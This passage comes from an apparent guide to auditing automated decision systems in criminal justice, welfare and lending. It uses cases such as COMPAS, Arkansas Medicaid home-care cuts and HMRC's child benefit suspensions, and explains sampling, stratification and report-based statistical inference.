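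Later work mostly confirmed the numbers on both sides. A 2016 reanalysis by Gong, summarised by Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at very similar rates. Dressel and Farid confirmed in 2018 that the error rates differed by race. They also found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula with two inputs matched it. This fits Garrett and Rudin's (2024) argument against the common assumption that secret, complicated tools in criminal justice must be more accurate. Zhang and Neill searched for subgroups that nobody had thought to compare, and found that in half of its risk groups COMPAS overestimated the risk for women whose first offence was minor. A search like this needs care, because an auditor who tests 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect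 about five false alarms.

The remaining disagreement is therefore over which error matters more, not over the arithmetic. In any case, an auditor of a system that affects liberty should report the false positive rate for each group, because false positives are people who may lose their freedom over something they were not going to do.

The COMPAS data also record arrests, which are an imperfect sign of crime, and the data alone can't correct for this. In Oakland, Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug arrests with a map of estimated drug use. They also ran a published crime-forecasting algorithm on the police records in a simulation. The algorithm mainly targeted two areas with largely non-white, poor populations for policing, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. If arrests are skewed like this, a tool can be well calibrated to the arrest records and still inaccurately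 predict how people behave.

### When nobody knows the right answer

COMPAS's critics could check its scores against an outcome, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Similarly, the example agency does not know which of its 20,000 refusals were wrong. It can't calculate a false negative rate from its log, because the log records the system's decisions but not the correct ones.

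In 2011 Idaho adopted a tool to set care budgets for people with disabilities. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the state had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. The tool's developers started with 3,512 records but used only the 733 they considered complete and reliable. One man's annual budget fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. A federal court later held that the tool's results were so unreliable that they violated his constitutional right to due process, and that of thousands of others.

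Sometimes a log contains a column that seems to record the correct answers. Michigan's unemployment system made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, about five times as many as its predecessor. A state review later determined that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Brown and colleagues. An auditor who took the log's "fraud" entries as established fact could have wrongly concluded that the system was good at finding fraud.

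### Wrong decisions that look normal in the log

Even when the correct answer is knowable, a wrong input can make a bad decision look routine. Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in New York prisons for his part in a fatal armed robbery at 16. By July 2016 he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. (ProPublica had studied a different COMPAS score.) Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that Rodríguez traced the problem to question 19, where the evaluator had answered yes when asked whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues".

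The formula was a trade secret, so Rodríguez could not calculate how much that answer had affected his score. Instead he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers were the same as his except for question 19. Another prisoner had his answer to that question changed from yes to no at a reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence for a comparison made inside a prison, though it comes from very few cases. The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody corrected the score. The board granted him parole in January 2017 with the wrong score still on file. Nobody can know whether it would have granted parole six months earlier if the score had been right.

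A statistical test would probably have missed his case, because the high score followed correctly from the answer. But an auditor might have found it in the log, because New York's version of COMPAS also used the prisoner's official disciplinary record. The auditor could have listed everyone with a clean record and a yes to question 19. Checks for contradictory fields like this take little work, and they catch mistakes that no comparison of groups will find. However, they need a second field to compare with, and many inputs have none. COMPAS takes up to 137 inputs from a questionnaire, and *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* notes that errors are common when a system relies on data typed in by hand.

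In Arkansas, the mistake was in the software. Nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person would get through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* recounts that the state began setting the hours with an algorithm in January 2016. The state hoped this would make decisions more objective. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reported that 47% of participants lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

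*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes two faults that a lawsuit exposed. A lawyer asked Brant Fries, who had helped design the algorithm, to work out the category of one plaintiff, a 90-year-old woman, from her assessment. The state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation and restored her hours. Its software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. The vendor's president called this second fault "an error on our part".

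The usual comparisons by race or sex could easily have missed this error, because people in every group have cerebral palsy. A comparison by diagnosis, before and after January 2016, had a better chance of finding it. But the new system had cut the hours of nearly half the participants by design, so a large cut for people with cerebral palsy might not have stood out. Running the logged inputs through the old software is a useful check for other purposes, but here it would have reproduced the wrong hours. Someone who knew how the algorithm was supposed to work exposed the error in the plaintiff's case by doing a separate calculation. Auditors can do the same with a small sample if someone can supply the specification. In Arkansas, this was uncertain. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of no one in the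 department who could.

The diabetes fault is harder to classify. Fries later told the state that about 19% of beneficiaries had lost out because of the omission, but he did not consider it an error. New York also used the version without diabetes, and he thought the choice between the two was very marginal, though his report rated the version with diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas. An auditor can establish how many people each version affects, but whether the state was wrong to use the less generous one depends on what it had told the public it would use.

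### People and harms outside the log

Successful appeals are a poor measure of error, as the Medicare figures showed, and in Arkansas they would have revealed little. Of 196 people who appealed during one period before the court ruling, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. People can't easily contest a coding error they can't see. Lecher reports that when officials discovered the cerebral palsy problem, they discussed by email whether those who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut. One official eventually argued that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

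People who never apply, or who give up halfway, may leave no decision in the log, as happened with South Africa's grant. New York's hiring law has a similar gap by design, because it does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or chooses whom to invite to apply. If such a tool never showed a job to older women, the effect would not appear in any impact ratio.

The problem may soon grow in the United States. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that from 2027, Medicaid and the food-aid programme SNAP will impose stricter work requirements and make people prove their eligibility more often, and that states are giving some of this work to AI. Eligible people can already lose benefits because of small discrepancies between forms. If an agency records a missed renewal as a closed case, auditors who look only at denials won't find it. They should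 also ask for closures, withdrawals and unfinished applications, and count how many people drop out at each step.

Finally, a log gives each denial or risk rating one row, however much it harms the person. Plaintiffs in an Arkansas state lawsuit alleged that their care hours were cut by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the lawyers' side, describes people who lay in their own waste or developed bed sores because no one came to turn them. Webster (2025), in *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a "Moderate Risk"*, describes Calvin Alexander, a Louisiana prisoner who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence when the "moderate risk" rating ended his eligibility for parole.

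The duration of a harm is easier to recover than its severity, because auditors can often count the days between a wrong denial and the payment that corrected it. Even this count can understate the harm when the correction is still in dispute. Eppink (2023), the lawyer who challenged Idaho's care budgets, told a US Senate committee that his clients were still litigating more than seven years after winning in court. To find out what happened to people in the meantime, auditors have to read the files and ask the people affected.

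## Choosing which cases to examine

The auditors of the hypothetical benefits agency have 20,000 denials to check but only enough reviewers to read 400. Which 400 they should read depends on whether they want to know how often the agency wrongly denies people benefits or what causes those errors.

Auditors who want to estimate how often a system wrongly denies claims need a random sample in which every denial has a known chance of selection. To find out how those errors happen, they usually do better to pick informative cases, such as two nearly identical claims with opposite results, or a claimant whom the system approved in March and refused in April on the same income. A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a coding mistake caused 100 of the 20,000 denials, a random sample of 400 would contain about two of them on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. An auditor who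 suspected the mistake could search the log for the type of claim it affects and read those files first.

### Why a hand-picked sample has no error rate

Suppose the auditors' automatic rule marked 4,000 of 20,000 denials as doubtful. The auditors sample the marked denials and the other 16,000 separately, as two strata, and expect 40% of the first stratum and 8% of the second to be wrong. That would make 1,600 wrong denials in the first and 1,280 in the second, for a total of 2,880, or 14.4% of all denials.

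Now suppose an investigator picks 400 files that look bad, and 300 of them turn out to be wrong. The 75% rate shows that the investigator is good at spotting bad files, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the other 19,600. With 2,880 wrong denials to choose from or avoid, the error rate in 400 hand-picked files could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on whether a skilled investigator or a skilled defender of the agency picked them. Reading more files chosen in the same way would not remove this bias.

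A random sample can also give a misleading raw figure, but auditors can correct it. If they drew 200 files at random from each stratum, they would expect about 80 wrong denials among the marked files and 16 among the unmarked ones. The resulting rate of 24% (96 out of 400) is far above the 14.4% rate across all denials because marked files are over-represented. Auditors can correct for this by counting each marked file as 20 denials and each unmarked file as 80. They can't do the same with hand-picked files or volunteered complaints, because nobody knows how many denials each one represents.

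The investigator's 300 files prove that the agency wrongly denied at least 300 people. They may also show which rule or data source was responsible, and the agency could start fixing it without waiting for an estimate of the error rate.

### How many files to read

For a simple random sample, in which every denial has the same chance of selection, the number of files needed to estimate a proportion is

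n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

In this formula, p is the rate the auditors expect, e is the margin of error they will accept, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. With an expected rate of 14.4% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the auditors would need 1.96² × 0.144 × 0.856 / 0.03², or about 527 files. A margin of 5 points would need only 190. Auditors who have no estimate of the rate can set p at 0.5, which gives the largest sample size for a given margin. For a margin of 5 points, that is 385 files.

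The formula does not include the number of denials, so a random sample of 400 gives a margin of about 3.4 points whether it comes from 20,000 denials or 2 million. A correction for small populations reduces the number of files needed, but it hardly matters here. Halving the margin takes four times as many files, so the agency's auditors would need to review 1,600 to get from 3.4 points to 1.7.

Comparing two groups requires even more files. Group B received 49% of the agency's denials, so a simple random sample of 400 would include about 200 files from each group. If the overall error rate was 14.4%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' error rates would be about 7 points. The auditors could therefore miss a difference of 4 or 5 points, which would matter a great deal to group B. To measure the difference to within 3 points, they would need about 1,050 files from each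 group. Auditors should do this calculation before promising to compare groups.

The auditors should draw the sample themselves, using a random-number generator, and record its starting value so that someone else can reproduce the sample. If the agency picks the files, or learns months ahead which ones the auditors will read, its staff can tidy them.

### Dividing 400 reviews between the strata

A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 80 marked denials. In a stratified sample, the auditors decide how many files to take from each stratum and then choose at random within it. The margin of error on the overall rate becomes

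e = 1.96 × √[W₁² p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where W is each stratum's share of all denials (0.2 and 0.8 here), p is its expected error rate and n is the number of files the auditors read from it.

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to minimize this margin for a given number of files. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no result is √[p(1 − p)]. Larger strata and strata with less predictable results therefore get more files. The product is 4,000 × 0.490 = 1,960 for the marked denials and 16,000 × 0.271 = 4,340 for the unmarked ones. The marked stratum therefore gets 31% of the 400 files, or 124, and the unmarked stratum gets 276.

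| Plan | Marked files | Unmarked files | Margin, all denials | Margin, marked | Margin, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 80 | about 320 | 3.4 points | 10.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 3.3 points | 6.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 124 | 276 | 3.1 points | 8.6 points | 3.2 points |

A simple random sample would need almost 500 files to match the margin from Neyman allocation, so Neyman allocation saves nearly 100 reviews. Its overall margin is 3.1 points, compared with 3.3 for the equal split, a difference that is unlikely to change what anyone does about the agency. The equal split gives a more precise estimate for the marked stratum, narrowing the interval from about 31–49% to 33–47%. That could matter if the agency has to decide whether to reopen all 4,000 marked denials, because it will want to know how many of them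 are wrong. The equal split is therefore probably the better choice for this audit.

The equal split carries a risk because all these margins depend on guesses about error rates that the auditors have not yet measured. If the marking rule worked badly and 20% of the unmarked denials were wrong, the equal split would give an overall margin of 4.6 points, worse than the 4.2 points from a simple random sample. As a precaution, the auditors can first read 50 random files from each stratum, then divide the remaining 300 between the strata using a rule they wrote down beforehand.

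However the auditors split the sample, they have to include some unmarked denials. If their expectations are right, the error rate there is only 8%, compared with 40% among marked denials, but the unmarked group still contains 44% of the people the agency wrongly denied.

### How US bank examiners choose loan files

The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* give US bank examiners a detailed method for choosing informative cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and three other financial regulators issued the procedures in 2009. Examiners use the method mainly to look for disparate treatment.

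Examiners start by choosing "focal points". Each combines a loan product, a market, an office that makes decisions, a period and two groups to compare, for example Black and white applicants who sought to refinance a mortgage through one office last year. Examiners look for warning signs such as large gaps in refusal rates or processing times, vague lending criteria, frequent exceptions and complaints. They also favour focal points with reliable data and many loans. At a large bank, they study a few risky markets in depth instead of dividing their file reviews proportionally among all markets. Estimating the bank's overall error rate would require covering every market.

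For each focal point, examiners take one sample of refusals from the protected group and another of approvals from the control group, the group they use for comparison. The FDIC's *Appendix* to its current procedures sets these sizes:

| Decisions in the period | Files to review |
|---|---|
| 5–50 refusals, protected group | All |
| 51–150 refusals | 51 to 100 |
| More than 150 refusals | 75 to 150 |
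| 20–50 approvals, control group | 20 to 50 |
| 51–250 approvals | 51 to 125 |
| More than 250 approvals | 100 to 300 |

The sample of approvals also can't be more than five times the sample of denials. Within each range, examiners choose a number based on the risk they see, and they may read fewer files at a lender with good safeguards. The sizes are not calculated from a margin of error. For the example agency, with 9,800 denials in group B and 49,800 approvals in group A, the table would allow at most 150 denials and 300 approvals. Reading those 450 files would take more work than the auditors' 400 reviews and would still not produce an error rate.

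Examiners normally skip a focal point with fewer than five refusals or 20 approvals, but the interagency procedures allow exceptions. If a lender approved almost all of 100 control-group applicants and refused all four from the protected group, examiners would have strong reason to investigate.

To fill the sample, the auditors first take every case in which staff made an exception to the lending rules or overrode a credit score. Next they look for marginal cases, which are close to the line between approval and refusal, and they choose at random only to fill any remaining places. They then set aside every file that turns out not to be marginal.

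The FDIC's list of marginal refusals includes near misses, as well as applications that the lender refused unusually fast, over a trivial paperwork rule, or without taking reasonable steps to get missing information. It also includes some applicants who seem far from qualifying. For example, an applicant whose debts take up 50% of income, when the limit is 36%, may own assets that could pay off enough debt to qualify. Marginal approvals include applicants who barely met the standard, or who met it only because staff waived a requirement or helped them.

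The main reason to read approved files is to see what help the lender gave those applicants. The procedures describe a couple who applied for a car loan and had a court judgment on their credit report. The lender discussed it with them, learned that a court had since cancelled the judgment, and approved the loan. The lender refused a minority couple with adverse information on their report without discussing it with them. Read alone, the refused couple's file would look like an ordinary refusal for bad credit.

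To compare the files, examiners group refused applicants from the protected group by the lender's stated reason and rank them by how far they fell short. The applicant who came closest to qualifying becomes the "benchmark". Examiners then look for "overlaps", approved applicants in the control group who were no better qualified than the benchmark. If the lender helped only one applicant qualify, examiners have to compare both on the same terms. In one example, a lender counted an approved applicant's overtime pay, which lowered that person's debts to 42% of income. A refused applicant's debts were 46% of income, but would have been 41% if the lender had counted overtime for that person too. Examiners should use the 41% figure, which makes the approved applicant an overlap.

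Examiners ask the lender to explain an overlap, and the lender may have a good reason for it. A lender might say that it approved someone because of a long relationship with the bank. Examiners would then check whether the lender had given protected-group applicants the same advantage. If they find some evidence of violations but not enough to establish a pattern, they read more files.

When a lender uses credit scores, examiners focus this comparison on overrides. Suppose staff approved a white applicant with a score below the cut-off because she had a steady job. Examiners would look for Black applicants the lender refused even though their scores were at least as high and their jobs were as steady. An auditor of any scoring system can use the same test if the log records when people override the system.

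Examiners can save work by relying on a lender's review of its own files, but they have to check it by comparing a tenth of the files in each group, up to 50, with the data the lender used. The lender must have chosen the files it reviewed either at random or to focus on marginal applicants.

### Which of these rules still apply

The file-selection rules were still in force at the OCC and FDIC in early December 2026, but both regulators have stopped examining for disparate impact. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023), contains the interagency procedures, including the sample-size tables and the guidance on marginal cases. In July 2025, after a presidential order against the use of disparate impact, the OCC told examiners to stop examining for it in a bulletin, *Fair Lending* (2025). Examinations for disparate treatment continue. In August 2025, the FDIC also removed disparate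 impact from its *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), but kept the two samples, the priority for overrides and the benchmark comparison.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the provisions supporting disparate-impact claims from Regulation B, the main federal regulation against discrimination in credit, effective 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The CFPB revised its review procedures two days after the change took effect, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that their structure is largely unchanged. According to *FDIC Consumer Compliance Examinations* (Pérez, 2026), a post on a technology company's blog, the FDIC will request less information before examinations from January 2027 and will start updating its manual in stages that month.

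The loss of disparate impact changes the file comparison less than it might seem, since the 2009 procedures did not direct examiners to plan their work around it. But the loss exposes a limit of file comparison in auditing automated systems. A program that counts every deposit as income applies the same rule to both groups, so a search for overlaps would find nothing wrong, and someone has to question the rule itself.

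Marginal cases are also a less reliable guide when software makes the decision. They matter in lending because staff have the most discretion over them. Software with a fixed threshold has no discretion. A small input error can still push a marginal case over the threshold, but large errors push people far beyond it. In the South African grant case, the burial money was well over the limit, so an auditor who read only marginal refusals would probably have missed the case.

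### Using a regression to find telling cases

The political scientist Evan Lieberman proposes another way to choose cases in *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research* (2005). He wrote about comparing countries, but the method works for denials too. Researchers fit a regression to all the cases, then closely study a few, chosen by how well the regression predicted their results. If the regression seems to explain the results, they study well-predicted cases to check whether the supposed cause actually produced their results. If it does not, they include badly predicted cases to find out what the regression is missing.

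Reading the case files of well-predicted denials tests whether the logged factors mean what they appear to mean. Suppose the example agency's regression gives one claimant a 97% chance of denial because of a high logged income, and the system denied the claim. The file shows that most of the "income" was a burial contribution, so the denial was wrong even though the regression predicted it well.

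Cases that the regression predicted badly can reveal missing factors. For example, if a claimant with a predicted 4% chance of denial was denied, the file might show that an officer rejected the claim over an unreturned form, which the log has no field for. The auditors may then be able to collect data on missing factors like this and add them to the regression. Surprising approvals are also useful because they can show who benefits from exceptions.

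A single surprising case is weak evidence, because unlikely denials happen even when the regression is perfectly accurate. If 10,000 claims each have a 4% chance of denial, about 400 will be denied, so auditors should look for the same explanation in several files. Another political scientist, Ingo Rohlfing, argued in *What You See and What You Get* (2008) that if a regression omits something important, it may also misidentify which cases are well predicted. This more serious problem is a good reason to read some well-predicted and some poorly predicted cases even when the regression appears to fit. Auditors should keep these files separate from the 400 random ones and leave them out of the error rate.

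### Mistakes that spoil a sample

If auditors sample only appeals, their results depend on who appeals and how the appeal works, as the Medicare and Arkansas figures showed. Auditors are often tempted to do this because the files are complete and someone has already argued about them. Appealed denials belong in the audit sample, with the same chance of selection as other denials in their stratum.

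If the agency cannot find some of the sampled files, the auditors should keep those cases in the sample rather than replace them, because the files may be missing for a reason connected with the errors. An office might, for example, lose payslips and then refuse people for not sending them, and replacing its missing files would hide this. The auditors should try to rebuild the files from the claimants' copies and report how much any remaining gaps could affect the error rate. Suppose 40 files from a simple random sample of 400 are missing and none can be rebuilt. If the decisions in 52 of the 360 available files were wrong, the error rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 13% (52 of 400) to 23% (92 of 400), before allowing for sampling error.

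Leaving out approvals can lead auditors to blame the wrong cause. If three-quarters of the wrong denials had no payslip on file, the missing payslips would look like the cause. But if three-quarters of comparable approved claims had no payslip either, the cause must be something else. Auditors need a separate sample of approvals to make this comparison, and to find people the agency wrongly paid, if the audit covers that.

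Auditors can also spoil a good sample by changing its size in response to the results. Suppose they test whether the error rate differs from an official target after 100, 200, 300 and 400 files, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the agency is exactly on target, they will wrongly report a difference about 13% of the time. Bank examiners can reasonably read more files when they see signs of a violation, because they are trying to establish whether a pattern exists. Auditors estimating a rate should fix the number of files in advance, or write down a rule for extending the sample and use a statistical method that accounts for the repeated tests.

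## Collecting reports from people affected

While reviewers read the random sample of files, the auditors can collect case reports from claimants, representatives and staff. A case file holds what the agency asked for and kept, but a claimant may know something the agency never asked about, such as which airport she flew home through. The people who come forward are not a random sample, so auditors have to work out which conclusions their reports can support.

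### How parents exposed a faulty fraud check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit, generally only to people who live in the UK. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared benefit records with airline passenger data and flagged people who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff then checked payroll tax records and dropped anyone who still had a job in the UK. Those staff were not available when the full scheme began in August 2025, so HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

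The passenger data was known to include flights that people had booked but not taken, and to leave out journeys home by ferry, train or across the Irish land border. In late October, The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) described "Maria", a Belfast mother who had flown to Italy in May and returned through Dublin. Nobody checks passports between Dublin and Belfast, so the Home Office had no record of her return. Maria pointed out that HMRC's own payroll records would have shown she was working in Northern Ireland. A local MP said he was representing 14 families.

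Even a few similar accounts can reveal how an error happens. Here they described a recorded flight, a return that the Home Office could not see, and a suspension. But returning through Dublin did not explain every case. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* described Simon Pilbrow, who lost his payments even though he had flown both out of and back into Heathrow in 2023. Auditors should look for reports that don't fit their first theory before they tell an agency what to fix.

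HMRC could have found the fault in its own data before the parents gave their accounts. The error rate in Northern Ireland had been almost 80% in the pilot, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. Staff had also noticed more calls from claimants by mid-October. The parents' accounts still came before the official statistics on the rollout.

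HMRC revised those figures several times. In January 2026 it reported that it had resumed 17,048 of the 23,794 payments (72%), according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). In March it lowered its figure for families whose payments were wrongly suspended to about 13,700. In September HMRC's chief executive wrote to a parliamentary committee that about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. HMRC had originally counted only 346 people there.

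The order in which HMRC closed cases distorted the early figures. HMRC could quickly confirm the eligibility of people who had payroll records or who telephoned, so 92% of the cases closed by the end of November were eligible. By July 2026 the share had fallen to 61%. An auditor who treated the first closed cases as typical would have greatly overstated the error rate.

Even the 61% figure could be too high or too low. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who never opened the letter or could not gather the evidence. About 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. On the other hand, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thought had probably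 lowered the standard of evidence. Re-deciding a random sample of cases from both groups would give a better estimate.

HMRC told the watchdog that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, called the process an "AI-driven system". The data match largely determined whose payments staff suspended, so an auditor doesn't need to settle whether the process was AI.

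### Who reports and who stays silent

The HMRC case also shows why the choice of channel matters, because someone monitoring only formal complaints would have missed the problem. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise in October 2025, but calls from claimants in the scheme rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC was opening many more cases at the time, which would have produced more calls anyway, but calls also rose from 4% to 16% of open enquiries.

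HMRC later cited the low numbers of complaints and compensation payments as evidence about claimants' experience. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about one person for every 280 of the 14,156 claimants it had cleared. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so the figure is weak evidence of how many suffered either. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for every suspended claim, though some people probably called several times.

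These totals don't show which claimants called or complained. People are generally least likely to report a wrong decision if they don't know it was wrong, can't read the letter, have no time to wait on the phone, or fear that complaining will make things worse. Some of these problems also make a wrong denial more likely, so reports can be scarcest where errors are most common. For example, a claimant who struggles with English may fill in a form incorrectly, lose the benefit, and then not appeal.

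The number of reports can also be high for reasons unrelated to the error rate. News coverage prompts people to check old letters, and a good advice centre can lead to dozens of complaints from one neighbourhood. Auditors should record when and how each report arrived so they can see whether a sudden increase followed a software update or a newspaper article.

### Comparing the sources

Each source reaches different people, so auditors should use several.

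| Source | Main strength | Whom or what it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and calls | Early signs of a sudden change | People who don't realise the decision was wrong |
| Appeals | Documents and arguments from both sides | People who missed the deadline or gave up |
| Advice agencies and elected representatives | Similar cases that one adviser has compared | People who live far from help or never seek it |
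| Staff | Faults and workarounds that claimants can't see | Practices that staff consider normal or fear to discuss |
| Interviews with sampled claimants | Experiences of people who never complained | People who have moved or don't answer |
| Public reporting systems | Patterns across offices or organisations | People who have never heard of the system |

Advisers may notice a pattern before the agency explains it, but they may also not know how it is checking claims. In October 2025 one UK adviser emailed HMRC to ask whether it was checking claims against flight records, because journalists had started asking about it. Advisers can also identify legal problems that a claimant might miss. Law Centre NI, a legal advice body in Northern Ireland, said that suspending payments without adequate evidence was arguably unlawful, and that the effect on Northern Ireland might be unlawful discrimination.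 Advisers later suggested that HMRC's new letters should ask whether the person had actually travelled, which would have caught the cancelled trips.

Complaint channels also have to work. New York City misrouted complaint calls about hiring tools, as a later section describes. *Outsider Oversight* observes that public inspections are more likely to begin with a complaint or a sign of risk than to cover everyone, so an organisation may avoid inspection if complaints about it don't get through.

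Auditors also need to avoid counting the same person more than once. A parent might call HMRC, appeal, write to an MP and speak to a journalist, which would produce four records of one suspension. Maria's account appeared in at least three of The Detail's articles. The example agency's auditors give each claimant one identifier across all sources and count people rather than records. They keep every version of each account because the differences may matter later.

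### What a group's share of reports can show

Suppose the example agency's auditors receive 500 reports of wrong denials, each from a different person, and 300 come from group B. This group makes 40% of claims but 60% of reports, or 1.5 times its share of claims. Either the agency wrongly denies group B more often, or people in group B are more likely to report.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) explains what an auditor can infer from such a figure. It defines the report-to-incidence ratio as the share of people who report a harm divided by the share who suffer it. At the example agency, 500 of 100,000 claimants reported a wrong denial, and the auditors expect to find about 2,880 wrong denials. The ratio would be 0.5% / 2.88%, or 0.17, or about one report for every six wrong denials. Mistaken reports count too, so a group's ratio can be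 high because its members report more real errors or because they report more correct decisions as errors.

An auditor rarely knows this ratio but may be willing to assume a limit on how much it varies between groups. Proposition 3.2 in the paper uses that limit. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

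relative risk ≥ β / b

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for the whole population. The proof takes a few lines. Write P(R) for the probability that a person reports and P(Y) for the probability that a person suffers the harm, with "| G" meaning "among members of group G". The group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average one is

[P(R | G) / P(Y | G)] / [P(R) / P(Y)] = [P(R | G) / P(R)] / [P(Y | G) / P(Y)]

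The last bracket is the relative risk. By Bayes' rule, P(R | G) / P(R) equals P(G | R) / P(G), which is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. Rearranging gives

relative risk = (share of reports / share of population) / (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio)

The top of this fraction is at least β and the bottom is at most b, so the relative risk is at least β / b.

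If group B's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its relative risk is at least 1.5 / 1.25, or 1.2. The average includes group B itself, so the gap between the two groups is larger than this. Group A's rate could be at most 0.87 times the average, which would make claimants in group B at least about 1.4 times as likely to be wrongly denied as those in group A. But if group B's ratio could be 1.5 times the average, the lower limit on its relative risk falls to 1, and the reports are consistent with equal risk and don't establish a disparity.

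These figures don't account for chance. With 500 reports, the 95% confidence interval for group B's share is about 56% to 64%, so the over-representation could be as low as 1.39. That would lower the minimum relative risk under the first assumption from 1.2 to 1.1.

The auditors must also choose the right population for comparison. Group B makes 40% of claims but receives 49% of denials. Its share of reports is 1.22 times its share of denials, and dividing that by 1.25 gives less than 1. The reports could therefore support a finding that people in group B face a higher risk of wrong denial when they apply, but not that a denial in group B is more likely to be wrong.

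This method can miss a disadvantaged group that rarely reports. If group B sent 40% of the reports, matching its share of the population, but its report-to-incidence ratio was half the average, its relative risk would be 2. An auditor who inferred equal risk from the lack of over-representation would be badly wrong.

To help test the assumption about reporting, the auditors can look up each wrongly denied person from the random sample in the complaints register and compare how often the two groups complained. But they expect about 96 wrong denials among the 400 files, and probably fewer than 20 of those people will have complained. That is enough to detect a very large difference in reporting but not to distinguish a limit of 1.25 from one of 1.5.

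Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the rate of harm under stronger assumptions. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of a group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members report, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. If t is greater than f, the group's rate of harm is at least (β − f) / (t − f). With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has suffered the harm. If t is 3 instead, the minimum falls to a quarter. Auditors can't determine t or f from reports alone, so those who have a random sample should use it to estimate the error rate.

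### Monitoring reports as they arrive

The example agency's auditors could wait until they had all 500 reports, but a regulator monitoring a live system would want to notice a problem sooner. Running an ordinary significance test after every report would increase the risk of a false alarm, as repeated checks do with file samples. If the regulator kept testing indefinitely, it would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

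A sequential test allows repeated checking, and Dai and colleagues recommend one based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from group B. The odds are fair if group B's share of reports is exactly β times its share of claimants. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler can't expect to make money with any strategy. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many reports arrive. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the true share is higher.

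After each report, the test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here μ is the group's share of the population, x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The paper adds up logarithms instead of multiplying, which is equivalent:

ω (new) = ω (old) + ln[1 + λ(x − βμ)]

The score ω starts at 0. The test raises an alarm when ω passes ln(number of groups / α), where α is the acceptable chance of any false alarm. Dividing α by the number of groups keeps the overall risk at α. λ can change during the test, increasing the bet after evidence that the group is over-represented, but each bet must be fixed before the next report arrives.

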